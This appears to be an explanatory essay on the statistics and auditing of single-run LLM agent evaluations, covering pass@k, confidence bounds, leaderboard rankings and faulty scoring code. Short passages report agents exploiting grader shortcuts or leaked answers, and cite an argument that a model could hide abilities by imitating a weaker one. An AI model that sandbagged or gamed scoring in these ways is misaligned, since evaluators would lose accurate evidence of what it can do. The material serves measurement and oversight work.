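# What one observational run of language-model agents can and cannot show about model capability

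## What a single run consists of and where its score comes from

A language-model agent is a system in which a language model, a program that generates text, can take actions through other software. The model produces a request, such as a command to search a database or edit a file. The software carries out the request and returns the result, which the model uses to produce its next request. To find out how good these agents are, developers and researchers give them tasks and score what happens. Often they do this only once, with a few agents attempting a list of tasks in one environment, and present the scores in a table. The table is primarily a record of what happened on that occasion and how a particular program scored it. Readers tend to treat it as a ranking of the models, but a single run seldom contains enough evidence to support conclusions about them.

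### The parts of an evaluation

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) defines a coding agent as a language model inside a harness, the program that controls what the model sees, which tools it can call and when the work continues. Many papers call the harness a scaffold, and *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) lists its contents as prompts, tools and control logic. A model without a harness can only emit text, so Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, treats an evaluation of "an agent" as an evaluation of the harness and model together.

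A run's score measures the whole agent configuration, which is the model plus its harness, tools, prompts, settings and budget. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ask evaluators to state the operational context of any system they test: how they access the model, its temperature (how randomly it chooses each word), its tools, its budget of tokens or queries, and, where relevant, the hardware.

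The environment is the software world in which the agent acts. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), for example, tests customer-service agents in an imitation online shop and an imitation airline. The shop has a database of 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the agent has 15 tools, seven of which change the database. A written policy sets out what the agent may do for a customer, and another language model plays the customer. Each of the shop's 115 tasks consists of one customer's situation and a criterion for success.

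While the agent works, software saves everything it reads, writes and does. This record is the trajectory. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, write it as a chain:

C₁ ⊕ G₁ ⊕ R₁ ⊕ G₂ ⊕ R₂ ⊕ … ⊕ G_K ⊕ R_K

Here C₁ is the opening text (instructions and task), each G is something the model generated, each R is the environment's response, and ⊕ means "followed by". The chain includes the responses because the model reads each one before generating anything further, so a different response at step 3 can change everything from step 4 on. Scoring code then computes a score from the trajectory or the environment's final state, and the score table lists the averages.

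### One action, from the model's output to the table

In one of τ-bench's shop tasks, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's policy lets a customer return or exchange items from a delivered order only once, so she cannot do both. Under her instructions, she then prefers whichever option saves her more money and wants to know both amounts. The correct outcome is that she returns the bottle for $54.04.

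Suppose the agent has looked up the order, explained the choice and obtained her agreement. The model now generates a tool call, which contains the function name `return_delivered_order_items`, the order number, the bottle's item number and the payment method for the refund. A tool call is only text in an agreed format, so nothing has happened in the shop yet. The harness recognises the format and passes the call to the environment, which runs a short Python function. If the payment method were not in the customer's profile, the function would return an error message. Here the call succeeds, and the function marks the order as "return requested". This step is deterministic, so the same call on the same database always has the same effect.

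The harness adds the function's output to the conversation, and the model generates again. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) specifies that in such environments the agent keeps its turn after a tool call and passes it to the simulated customer after a message. The conversation ends when the model playing the customer outputs a stop marker.

Only then does the scoring code run. It computes

r = r_action × r_output

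The factor r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the one the correct actions would have produced, and 0 otherwise. The factor r_output is 1 if the agent's messages to the customer contain the necessary information, which in this task is the strings "54.04" and "41.64". An agent that returns the bottle correctly but omits the second amount therefore gets 0, the same as an agent that never answered. The agent's score is an average over the 115 shop tasks, so the whole conversation with Mei Davis changes it by 1/115, or 0.87 of a percentage point.

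Final-state scoring ignores efficiency and the quality of the interaction, as *A Matter of TASTE* points out. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent could issue the return without asking the customer to confirm it, which breaks the shop's policy, and still score 1. Conversely, Anthropic reports that in a later version of this benchmark, its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and got the customer a better deal, but the evaluation as written counted this as a failure.

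Scoring the database instead of the conversation makes sense because an agent can write that it has booked a flight when no reservation exists.

### Chances over several attempts

Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so an agent that handles Mei Davis's request correctly in one run may fail in the next. Evaluators describe this with three probabilities: pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k attempts succeed. Pass@k suits code generation, where a programmer can run tests and keep whichever attempt works. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for customer service because a shop needs to get the refund right every time.

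An agent with a 75 percent chance of success on each independent attempt has a pass@1 of 75 percent. Over three attempts, its chance of succeeding every time (pass^3) is 0.75³, about 42 percent, and its chance of succeeding at least once (pass@3) is 1 − 0.25³, about 98 percent.

In practice nobody knows the 75 percent and evaluators have to estimate it. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimates for that task are

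pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The evaluator then averages over tasks. The formulas need n to be at least k. With one attempt per task, n is 1, and the only quantity left to estimate is pass@1, from a single 0 or 1 for each task. Bjarnason and colleagues describe this as standard practice in research papers, model releases and public leaderboards: most researchers run the agent once per task and report the fraction that succeeded as pass@1.

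### Capability, performance and tendency

That fraction describes a performance, meaning what one configuration did on one occasion. Capability is what a model can do under stated conditions, and nobody observes it directly. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, treat it as psychologists treat ability in a test-taker: a hidden quantity that explains success on the tasks already tried and predicts success on others. In the model they start from, the chance of success on a task is

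P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the ability, b the difficulty of the task and a the sharpness with which success gives way to failure as tasks get harder. At θ = b the chance is one half, and more ability always helps.

*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) sets a much lower bar. It counts a question as within a model's capability if the model's chance of solving it in one attempt exceeds a threshold, typically between 0.1 and 1 percent. By that definition, a model that solves a problem once in fifty attempts is capable of solving it, but a single attempt will almost always fail and suggest that it isn't.

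Running each task only once can make a loss of capability look the same as a loss of reliability. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives an example with ten tasks and four attempts at each. The model starts by solving nine tasks on every attempt. If it loses capability, it might fail three of those tasks on every attempt and still solve the other six every time. If it loses reliability, it might still solve each of the nine on some attempts but none of them on all four. Someone who saw only one attempt at each task could see six successes out of ten in either case.

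A behavioural tendency is how often an agent acts in a certain way under stated conditions, such as cheating, cooperating or giving up. Tendencies also affect scores. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues imagine a system that prefers red and must pick the pot with more money. Offered $100 in a red pot and $101 in a blue one, it picks red and fails, even though it can compare the two numbers. With $200 in the blue pot, the same preference may do no harm. Unlike ability, a tendency can cause failure by being either too strong or too weak, so a reckless agent and an overly cautious one may fail the same task. All these failures appear as 0 in the score table.

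### What makes a run single, and why people settle for one

In an observational run, people watch and record what happens without repeating the run or deliberately changing anything to test a cause. AI Digest, for example, runs the AI Village, a shared environment in which models from several companies pursue open-ended goals on the real internet. Its *More capable AI, less money raised* compares the project to anthropology in a village rather than a laboratory experiment. By contrast, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka repeated their runs, testing six pairings of agent and model 52 times each with the same data, prompt, budget and type of machine. They then deliberately changed the model for another 156 runs. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 trajectories from repeated runs.

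A single run is limited in three ways. It happened once, and a long task list does not make up for this, because trying forty different tasks once each provides no second attempt at any task for comparison. It happened in one environment, with that environment's rules, tools and tasks. And it involved one small set of agents, usually the few configurations that were available. Where the agents share a world, as in simulated societies, they also affect one another's results.

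Cost is the usual explanation for running a benchmark only once. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compiles the cost of one pass over each of several benchmarks as of June 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues for an agent to resolve, one pass cost $715 with Claude 5, $760 with GPT-5.5 and $935 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. On SWE-bench Multimodal, one pass with Claude 5 cost $2,270, so ten passes would cost $22,700 for one configuration. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts across nine benchmarks and still had to rely on single runs for most of their evaluations.

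Cost does not explain every case, though. *Tracing the Cascade* (2026), which tested ten models on 1,295 scientific queries, reports single-run scores without error bars, citing prohibitive computational cost and established practice in the field. The whole evaluation cost roughly $350. Repeating it four times would have added about $1,400, which suggests that habit was part of the reason.

Other runs are hard to repeat whatever the budget. *Agents of Chaos* describes a study in which twenty researchers spent two weeks probing and trying to break a group of live agents. AI Digest could not restage the AI Village fundraiser as the first by AI agents, because one had already taken place. The model can also change. Kapoor and colleagues found that Together AI, which hosts models for others to use, had switched its DeepSeek R1 service to a newer version under the same name.

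Single runs are useful in other ways. One leak is enough to show that an agent can leak a customer's data, and *Agents of Chaos* bases its case for exploratory testing on this point. Open-ended runs also reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for. According to Tekofsky in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, the Village exists for this reason. A saved run also lets people check the measurement itself. In *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes how it used software that reads trajectories to find and fix cheating in its own evaluations. Kapoor and colleagues had spent about $1,000 testing an agent from τ-bench's official code when a similar search revealed that the agent's built-in examples included tasks from the test, which the scores alone would not have shown. They discarded the results.

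### An invented example

In this invented example, an online shop is looking for a customer service agent and tests four, A, B, C and D, each using a different model. Each agent attempts the same 40 tasks once, and the shop saves all 160 trajectories. The scoring code gives each attempt a 1 or a 0 and prints this table.

| Agent | Tasks attempted | Tasks credited | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 26 | 65.0% |
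| B | 40 | 23 | 57.5% |
| C | 40 | 22 | 55.0% |
| D | 40 | 15 | 37.5% |

The tempting reading is that A is the most capable model.

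## Deciding what kind of claim is being made

The shop's table could lead someone to claims ranging from "The scoring code gave agent A credit for 26 tasks," which nobody could dispute, to "A is the most capable model." In between are claims about what an agent can do and how often it does it. It helps to sort these claims before weighing any evidence, because they cover different populations. A claim's population is the set of attempts, past or possible, that it is about.

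| Claim | Population | What one run supplies |
|---|---|---|
| This happened | One trajectory | The record, which settles the matter if the log is complete |
| The scoring code can give credit for X | Every trajectory this version of the code might score | One example settles it; finding no example leaves it open |
| This configuration can do Y | Every attempt at Y it might make under the stated conditions | One earned success settles it; one failure leaves it open |
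| It does Y at rate p | The same attempts, averaged | A single 0 or 1 for each task |
| A is better than B | Attempts by both, over all the tasks, environments and harnesses the claim extends to | One difference between two averages, from one environment |
| Cause C produced the result | The same run with and without C | The order of events, but no run without C |

One conversation can prompt all six kinds of claim. Suppose a customer asks agent B to exchange a kettle. The exchange tool returns an error, B apologises and ends the conversation, and the scoring code gives it a 1. The trajectory shows that this happened and that the code can give credit for an exchange that never took place. It doesn't show whether B can exchange a kettle, how often B fails at exchanges, whether A is better at them, or whether the error made B give up. The error is the most likely reason, but B might have ended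 the conversation anyway. To find out, someone would have to restart the conversation from the same point several times, with the tool working and with it broken.

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, make a similar distinction for closed models, which users can reach only through a company's interface. They accept a closed model's success as an existence proof, meaning evidence that some system can do the task. They think evaluations and comparisons of closed models are reliable only in principle, partly because the company can change the model without notice. Accuracy at recognising prime numbers, for example, differed by up to 60 percent between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A success rate measured in March may therefore no longer hold in June, even though the record of what the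 model did in March is still true.

### Refuting a rule and estimating an average

The claim "the scoring code gives credit only for real success" covers every trajectory, so one undeserved credit refutes it, no matter how common such trajectories are or where this one came from. An evaluator can produce such a trajectory on purpose with a test agent that takes no useful action. If the code is deterministic, nobody needs to repeat the observation, because the same trajectory will always get the same score.

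Confirming the rule is much harder. The shop's code gave credit 86 times across the four agents. If someone read all 86 trajectories and found a real success in each, up to 3.4 percent of the code's credits could still be false, at 95 percent confidence. Even that bound assumes the 86 are a random sample of everything the code will ever credit.

A ranking is a claim about averages, so no single trajectory can refute it. B will still win some tasks even if A is better on average. The claim may also cover far more attempts than the run contains. Suppose the shop wants "A is better than B" to hold across ten similar shops and five harnesses, with 40 tasks in each shop and 20 attempts at each task. The claim then covers 10 × 5 × 40 × 20 = 40,000 attempts per agent, and the run contains 40 of them, or 0.1 percent.

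Such a small fraction can be enough, since opinion polls often reach a smaller share of voters. But pollsters try to draw people at random from the whole country, while the 40 attempts all come from one shop and one harness, with one attempt at each task.

### What one attempt shows about capability

Carro and colleagues point out that a failed attempt does not imply that the ability is missing, because capability and performance differ. They base their definition of capability partly on Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), and say that a system can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". An agent that runs out of time halfway through a refund might have finished it with more time.

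A single success and a single failure narrow down the success rate equally little, though. The standard exact 95 percent interval, called the Clopper-Pearson interval, excludes a success rate p if a result at least as extreme as the observed one would have less than a 2.5 percent chance at that rate. After one success in one attempt, that chance is p, so the interval runs from 0.025 to 1. After one failure, the chance is 1 − p, so the interval runs from 0 to 0.975.

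One success shows that an agent can do a task, but one failure doesn't show that it can't, because "can" usually means that the agent succeeds at least sometimes. If "can" meant "never fails", one failure would refute the claim and one success would leave it open.

How much one success proves therefore depends on the threshold. One success is enough by the low standard described earlier, which counts a 0.1 to 1 percent chance of success as capability, because the interval starts at 2.5 percent. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses a threshold meant to separate stable capability from lucky guesses. If that threshold were 50 percent, an agent would need five successes in a row to clear it at 95 percent confidence. If the threshold were 90 percent, it would need 29 in a row at the same confidence.

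The usual formula for error bars, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / n), fails here because it gives a width of zero whenever all attempts succeed or all attempts fail. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), a paper on error bars for small benchmarks, shows this happening on a 20-question test of tool use. It recommends either Wilson's interval, an approximation that works well in small samples, or a Bayesian interval. If all success rates are assumed equally likely at the start, the Bayesian interval is 0.16 to 0.99 after one success and 0.01 to 0.84 after one failure.

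Repeated failures do eventually say something. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the bound for small drug trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect. The same algebra works when no attempt succeeds. If the chance of success is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest rate still compatible with the failures:

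upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

| Failures in a row | Upper bound on success rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | – |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The first row uses 95 percent where the earlier interval used 97.5 because this bound is one-sided and puts the whole 5 percent risk of error at the upper end. The last row comes from *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which applies the bound to false alarms by a detector of AI-written text. For agents, the same row means that showing a configuration is incapable of one task, by the 0.1 percent standard, takes 2,995 runs without a success.

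The bound holds only if the attempts are independent, the evaluator fixed their number beforehand, and they are all attempts at the same task or at tasks drawn at random from one pool. Agent D failed 25 tasks in the shop's run, but it failed each of them once, so the first row of the table applies to any one of those tasks. The bound's confidence level is not the probability that the true rate lies below the bound.

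Even thousands of failures show only how the model performs in this configuration. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that models that fail without tools often succeed when given tools and better prompts. It also cites tests by the evaluation organisation METR in which such changes made a much larger difference on certain agentic tasks than changing the model version did.

A model could also hide an ability. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, argues that behavioural tests cannot expose a model that exactly imitates a weaker one. A model that draws finer distinctions between inputs than its evaluator does can ignore the extra ones and answer as though it never saw them. If its distinctions are coarser, it must give the same answer to two inputs that the evaluator knows to be different, and one of those answers will be wrong. Tests can therefore establish a minimum level of ability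 but not a maximum. Mahran's proof covers only the ability to tell inputs apart, which is necessary but not sufficient for doing a task. If a shop's refund agent fails, a missing tool or a confusing prompt is a more likely reason than concealment.

Before treating a success as evidence of capability, someone has to check that the scoring code gave credit for the right outcome and that the agent reached it by doing the task. The answer also must not have leaked into the model's training data or into files and examples that the agent could read. The agent that Kapoor and colleagues discarded had test tasks among its built-in examples, so it could have succeeded on those tasks without showing that it could handle a new customer.

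An agent with a 1 percent chance at each of 40 hard tasks has a 33 percent chance of solving at least one. If the writer then features a task it solved, the success still shows that the agent can do that task. But the interval from 0.025 to 1 for its success rate no longer applies, because the writer selected the attempt after seeing the result.

### Better at what, and with what held fixed

The claim "A is better than B" is incomplete until it specifies what A and B are. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, imagine two models that score 62 and 58 on the same agent benchmark. If both ran in the same harness under the same conditions, the scores compare the models in that harness. If separate teams built and tuned an agent around each model, the scores compare two complete agents, and the higher score may come from a better harness.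 If the evaluators deliberately varied the conditions, they were testing robustness, meaning whether a result holds when conditions change.

The paper says evaluators should declare two decisions to make clear what kind of claim they are making. The first is the candidate boundary, which defines the components being compared. The second is the condition policy, which determines whether everything outside that boundary is kept the same or varied according to a plan made in advance. Any important difference that fits neither description confounds the comparison. For example, if only one agent's harness retries failed tool calls, the resulting advantage is a legitimate part of a comparison between complete agents, but it confounds a comparison between models.

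If the shop put four models into its own harness, it should begin the sentence with "In our harness, with these settings, model A…". If four suppliers delivered finished agents, the shop has to make agent A the subject and should not use the word "model". Zhu and colleagues compare this with motor racing, where a fast lap is a result for the whole car and its driver, not for the engine.

The paper also answers the objection that evaluators should simply test the agents that companies deploy. That is the right test for a buyer choosing between finished agents, but a production harness often suits one particular model, so testing another model in it may measure how well the two fit together. This seems right to me as far as the wording of claims goes, but the paper explicitly leaves statistical adequacy aside, so a carefully worded comparison can still rest on three tasks.

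How agents rank can also depend on how success is measured. *AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) shows a snapshot of the τ-bench leaderboard in which the agents rank differently by pass@1 than by pass^4, and a single run can estimate only pass@1.

### When the data do not identify a winner

Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, turns these requirements into a procedure for a pair of agents. The evaluator first states the target (the mix of tasks that the claim is about), the source of the success labels and the smallest gap that would matter in practice, by default two percentage points. The procedure then estimates the gap on that mix of tasks, puts an interval around it and returns one of five labels, checking for them in this order:

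- "Unsupported" means that the target includes a kind of task that one of the agents never attempted.
- "Verifier-sensitive" means that expert labels and an automatic scorer pick different winners.
- "Underpowered" means that the interval includes zero or the gap is smaller than the margin.
- "Target-sensitive" means that changing the mix of tasks reverses the winner, or shifts the gap by more than the margin even after allowing for uncertainty.
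- "Stable" means that none of these problems applies, and only then does the procedure name a winner.

Huang applied it to the ten highest-scoring entries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues from 12 code repositories, and gave each repository equal weight. Of the 45 possible pairs, 5 were stable, 1 was target-sensitive and 39 were underpowered. No pair had a clear winner when the intervals were wide enough to hold for all 45 at once. The order of two close entries depended on the weighting. One solved 79.2 percent of the issues and the other 78.8 percent, a difference of two issues, but with the repositories weighted equally the scores became 76.8 and 78.0 percent.

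Entries at the top of a leaderboard are close together almost by definition, so this is a hard test. The procedure does identify winners in other data. Among four web agents in AgentRewardBench, a collection of trajectories with expert labels, four of the six pairs were stable. In simulations where one agent was better on every kind of task, the procedure returned "stable" in 99.7 percent of 300 trials.

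The shop's A and B would not pass. Their 7.5-point gap is well over the margin, but it amounts to three tasks. The case most favourable to A is that B solved only tasks that A also solved. The procedure calculates its interval by repeatedly drawing 40 tasks from the list, allowing repeats, and recalculating the gap each time. The chance that a draw includes none of the three tasks that only A solved is (37/40)⁴⁰, or 4.4 percent. The gap in those draws is zero, so the lower end of a 95 percent interval is also zero, and the label is "underpowered". If B also solved some tasks that A failed, the interval would be wider. A's lead over D might pass, depending on which tasks each solved.

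### How far one run should move an opinion

Declining to name a winner throws away information, because A did score higher than B, and evidence should shift beliefs even when it falls short of a conventional threshold. A shop that has to sign a contract tomorrow should therefore prefer A if nothing else separates them. The important question is how much the higher score should shift beliefs.

Suppose that before seeing the results, the shop considers every success rate equally likely for each agent. If it treats the 40 attempts as independent, the results raise the probability that A has a higher success rate than B on tasks like these from 50 percent to about 75 percent. The probability that A is the best of the four rises from 25 percent to roughly 66 percent, which leaves about one chance in three that another agent is better.

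These figures apply only to this shop's environment. Let q be the probability that whichever of two agents is better here is also better in some other environment. If the result here has probability x, and q doesn't depend on the size of the lead, the probability that A is better there too is

xq + (1 − x)(1 − q)

If q is 0.7, a figure I made up for illustration, A's 75 percent over B becomes 60 percent in the other environment. A's lead over D is much larger and gives an x of more than 99 percent, but the result for the other environment is still only about 70 percent. Running thousands more tasks in the same shop could raise x to 1, but it could not raise the result above q. It would also provide no evidence about q, because all the tasks would come from one environment.

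A saved run contains more evidence than its scores. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (LASR Labs and other institutes, 2026) tested whether the way a model solves easy tasks predicts how it will do on harder ones. A language model compared pairs of correct solutions to tasks that the three strongest models of the previous half-year had all solved, and the researchers converted its judgements into estimates of capability. The estimates for 16 newer models had an average squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for guessing the average capability of the older models.

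This is good evidence that two agents with the same score can differ in ways a reader can detect from their trajectories. But the method needed seven or eight older models whose capabilities the researchers had already measured on harder tasks, which the shop does not have. It also depended on new models working much like the old ones. When the researchers applied it to mathematics results from early 2025, the error was 0.24 for three conventional models. The method badly underestimated five of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with an error of 6.20.

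## Finding faults in the scoring code from a saved run

The shop's run is weak evidence about its four agents but strong evidence about the program that scored them. The scoring code is deterministic, so it always gives the same record the same score. If that score is wrong, the code has a fault, regardless of which model produced the record, how lucky the model was, or whether someone typed the record by hand.

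Wu (2026), in *Kepler*, distinguishes repeating a run from repeating its scoring. Wu published the logs of 50 runs on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules an agent has to work out by playing. No one can expect to reproduce the live runs exactly, but recomputing the scores from the logs is mechanical. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) examines the released scoring code of nine benchmarks without calling any model, by reading the code and, for some, running it on prepared inputs.

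Re-scoring a saved run works only if the record contains everything the scoring code reads. In OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer tasks, some of the scoring code looks for particular elements on live web pages. The websites later changed, which broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the section that uses the Chrome browser. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, estimate that this lowered one agent's score in that section by 28 percentage points. Re-scoring such a run later would require copies of the pages from the time of the run.

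### Saving the record and recomputing the scores

Before looking for faults, an evaluator should save five things:

- the task specification, including what the agent may use, what should stay hidden from it and how the task earns credit
- the trajectory, with the full text of each tool call and the files or addresses it touched
- the submitted result, such as a file, a message or the final database
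- the grader's output, including its raw values and any error messages
- the exact version of the scoring code

The first four come from the audit procedure in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which also stores a fingerprint of each submitted file so that later changes can be detected. Developers keep correcting their code, so nobody can tell which corrections a published table includes unless the version is recorded.

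The next step is to recompute every score from the lowest-level records (database rows, tool responses and event logs) and compare the results with the table. Summaries are a poor starting point because they may contain the error. Wu's program counted the actions in the raw logs for 363 completed game levels, since using fewer actions earns a higher score. The count matched the score file exactly on 354 levels. On the other nine, the file listed too many actions, to the agent's disadvantage. The costs in an early draft of Wu's paper were wrong because they came from a running total displayed by the agent software, which left out most of the text the provider had cached. Wu withdrew the resulting comparison with other systems.

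Recomputing can also expose a grader that never ran, a fault that *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) found behind leaderboard results that looked normal. Replaying the recorded actions in a second copy of the environment tests the environment itself. One set of Wu's runs scored 100.00 on a local copy of the games but 94.42 on the benchmark's own server. Two of the recordings contained a click outside the playing grid, which the local copy had accepted but the server rejected.

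None of this finds a wrong rule that the code applies consistently. To find one, someone has to read trajectories and decide independently whether the agent succeeded. The choice of trajectories limits what they can find. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examines 150 saved trajectories from five benchmarks, all scored as failures. Such a sample can reveal successes that the code missed but not undeserved credit. The shop should therefore read some of its 86 credited attempts and some of the 74 that got no credit.

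### Two agents whose scores are known in advance

A quicker check uses two test agents whose correct scores are known in advance. An agent that does nothing should get 0, and one that follows the reference solution supplied with the task should get full marks. Neither needs a language model, so the check takes very little compute.

On τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark with the simulated shop and airline, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that ends every conversation immediately scores 38 percent on the airline tasks and 6 percent on the shop tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o had scored 35 percent on the airline tasks.

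An agent that does nothing can get full credit on some tasks because some customers ask for things the policy forbids. In one airline task, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the booking and refuse if the ticket is non-refundable. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, so the scoring code checks that the final database matches the initial one. An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged, so r_action is 1 in the formula r = r_action × r_output. The task lists no text that the agent must send to the customer, so r_output is also 1 and the agent gets full credit. Its score on each task is the same in every trial, so its pass^k and pass@k are both 38 percent for any k.

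Subtracting 38 points from every airline score would not correct the table. An agent that scores 38 percent may have correctly refused every impossible request and failed everything else, or it may have granted all the forbidden refunds and solved well over half of the remaining tasks. Only a separate count for the impossible requests would distinguish the two agents.

An agent that does something other than the task can also earn credit. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that sends the customer the entire database. It scored 40 percent on the airline tasks and 9.6 percent on the shop tasks. It gets the same credit as an agent that does nothing for leaving the database unchanged, plus some credit for tasks where the scoring code searches the agent's messages for text that appears in the database.

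These tests are part of their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of questions for people who build or use benchmarks for agents. Most of its technical questions concern task validity or outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that a positive score indicates success. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks and found problems of task validity in seven and of outcome validity in seven. They chose the ten for their popularity and range, so seven in ten is not an estimate for benchmarks in general. By their assessment, six of the ten had an automatic reference solution, but only GAIA had published the score of a trivial agent. τ-bench was among the six, yet it also gave credit to an agent that said nothing. An evaluator needs both test agents because running a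 reference solution cannot detect that fault.

Scoring the reference solution can reveal the opposite fault, in which correct work loses marks. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports such faults in its own scoring. The benchmark has 97 tasks in which an agent analyses simulated factory data and must stop or change course when an early check shows that the next analysis would be invalid. The agent receives the data in batches, some of which stay locked until it declares the result of an earlier step. In one case, the lock required a declaration that no analysis on the correct route could produce, so the reference solution earned 0.706 instead of 1. An agent that worked flawlessly would have hit the same lock, and the score table would have made the lost marks look like the agent's mistake.

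Scoring code can pass both checks and still be wrong. In another of the nine defects that Peng and colleagues list, the reference solution mistakenly tested whether each factory process differed from zero instead of from its target value. Every process in the data was far from both values, so the two tests gave the same answer and the error went unnoticed through three control runs. In the corrected benchmark, the reference solution scores 1.000 and the do-nothing agent scores 0.000 on every task. Peng and colleagues point out that these scores show only that the scoring code and the reference solutions agree, and that both could contain the same misunderstanding.

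Independent readers found several of the remaining defects. Experts who reviewed trajectories without knowing which model produced them noticed that the code sometimes treated an early-stage analysis as proof of a later wrong turn. Correcting the timing changed 48 of 3,291 verdicts, or about 1.5 percent, which is small enough to go unnoticed in an average indefinitely.

### From an undeserved credit to a failing test

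Once a suspicious credit turns up, the evaluator runs the scoring code on that one record and follows the calculation to the line that produced the credit. Take agent B's kettle exchange, which got a 1 although the exchange tool had returned an error. Suppose the shop's scoring code looks like this:

```python
def score(task, calls, database):
    if task.kind == "exchange":
        return int(any(c.name == "exchange_item" for c in calls))
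    return int(database == task.expected_database)
```

The fault is in the third line. For exchanges, it checks whether the agent called the exchange tool but not whether the call worked. According to *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), several real benchmarks score the state the agent leaves behind, but MedAgentBench, a benchmark of medical record-keeping, scores changes to the records using only the agent's request, without checking the records afterwards.

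The last step is to strip the record down to the smallest input that still triggers the fault and turn it into a test:

```python
def test_failed_exchange_gets_no_credit():
    calls = [Call(name="exchange_item", result="error")]
    assert score(kettle_task, calls, starting_database) == 0
```

The test fails on the current code. It contains nothing about agent B, its model or the customer, so the shop can send it to whoever maintains the code without sharing any conversations. After the repair, the test will fail again if someone reintroduces the fault.

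Neither test agent would have exposed this fault. On the kettle task, the do-nothing agent makes no call and correctly gets 0, while the reference solution makes a successful call and correctly gets 1. Only an agent that tried and failed could expose the fault, so real agents' trajectories are worth keeping even when they are useless for ranking.

Deleting the special rule for exchanges and comparing databases for every task would make the kettle test pass. But an agent that stays silent would then get full credit whenever the correct response is to refuse an exchange, as happens on τ-bench. A better repair would also require evidence that the agent looked up the order and told the customer about the refusal. The evaluator should run both test agents again after each correction, because a correction can introduce a new fault.

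Code that treats missing evidence as success is especially worth looking for. In DMAIC-Bench, some agents wrote the name of an analysis with one part repeated. The scoring code did not recognise the name and recorded the analysis as not run. On tasks that test whether an agent knows when to stop, this counted as stopping, so an agent could get credit for good judgement because of a naming error. Such names appeared in 18 of 1,261 trials.

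### Whether a shortcut changed the score

An agent sometimes gets undeserved credit by reaching the right result through an unintended route, such as finding a published answer. The scoring code may then work exactly as its developers intended and still produce a misleading score. Shao and colleagues break the question into three parts: whether the benchmark exposed a shortcut, whether the agent used it, and whether the resulting score overstated the ability the task was meant to measure.

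Their audit works entirely from saved records. A program first searches each trajectory for places that deserve a closer look, such as the opening of a file that should have been private. A language model then examines one place at a time and answers the three questions, citing the exact event, file or line of grader output for each answer. Finally, a check confirms that the citations exist and match the record. Keeping the three answers apart prevents a suspicious action from counting as a misleading score, as these cases from the paper show:

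| What happened | Shortcut exposed | Agent used it | Score misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent submitted a publicly known optimal solution and got full marks for searching | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent read a hidden file, but the file did not affect its result | Yes | Yes | No |
| The expected answers were readable, but the agent did the work without them | Yes | No | No |
| The agent submitted nothing and got full marks | Yes | No | Yes |

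*UserSWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, applies a similar rule. Its reviewers mark a score as untrustworthy only if the flagged behaviour changed the final verdict.

The empty submission in the last row comes from WildClawBench, whose tasks include summarising a chapter of a book. The agent read the chapter and stopped without writing a summary. The benchmark's validity check marked the submission as invalid, but the scoring code did not use that result and awarded a perfect score. Nothing in the trajectory suggests that the agent tried to exploit anything. The case shows that the three links do not always form a chain, since a fault in the scoring code can produce a misleading score even when the agent does nothing to cause it.

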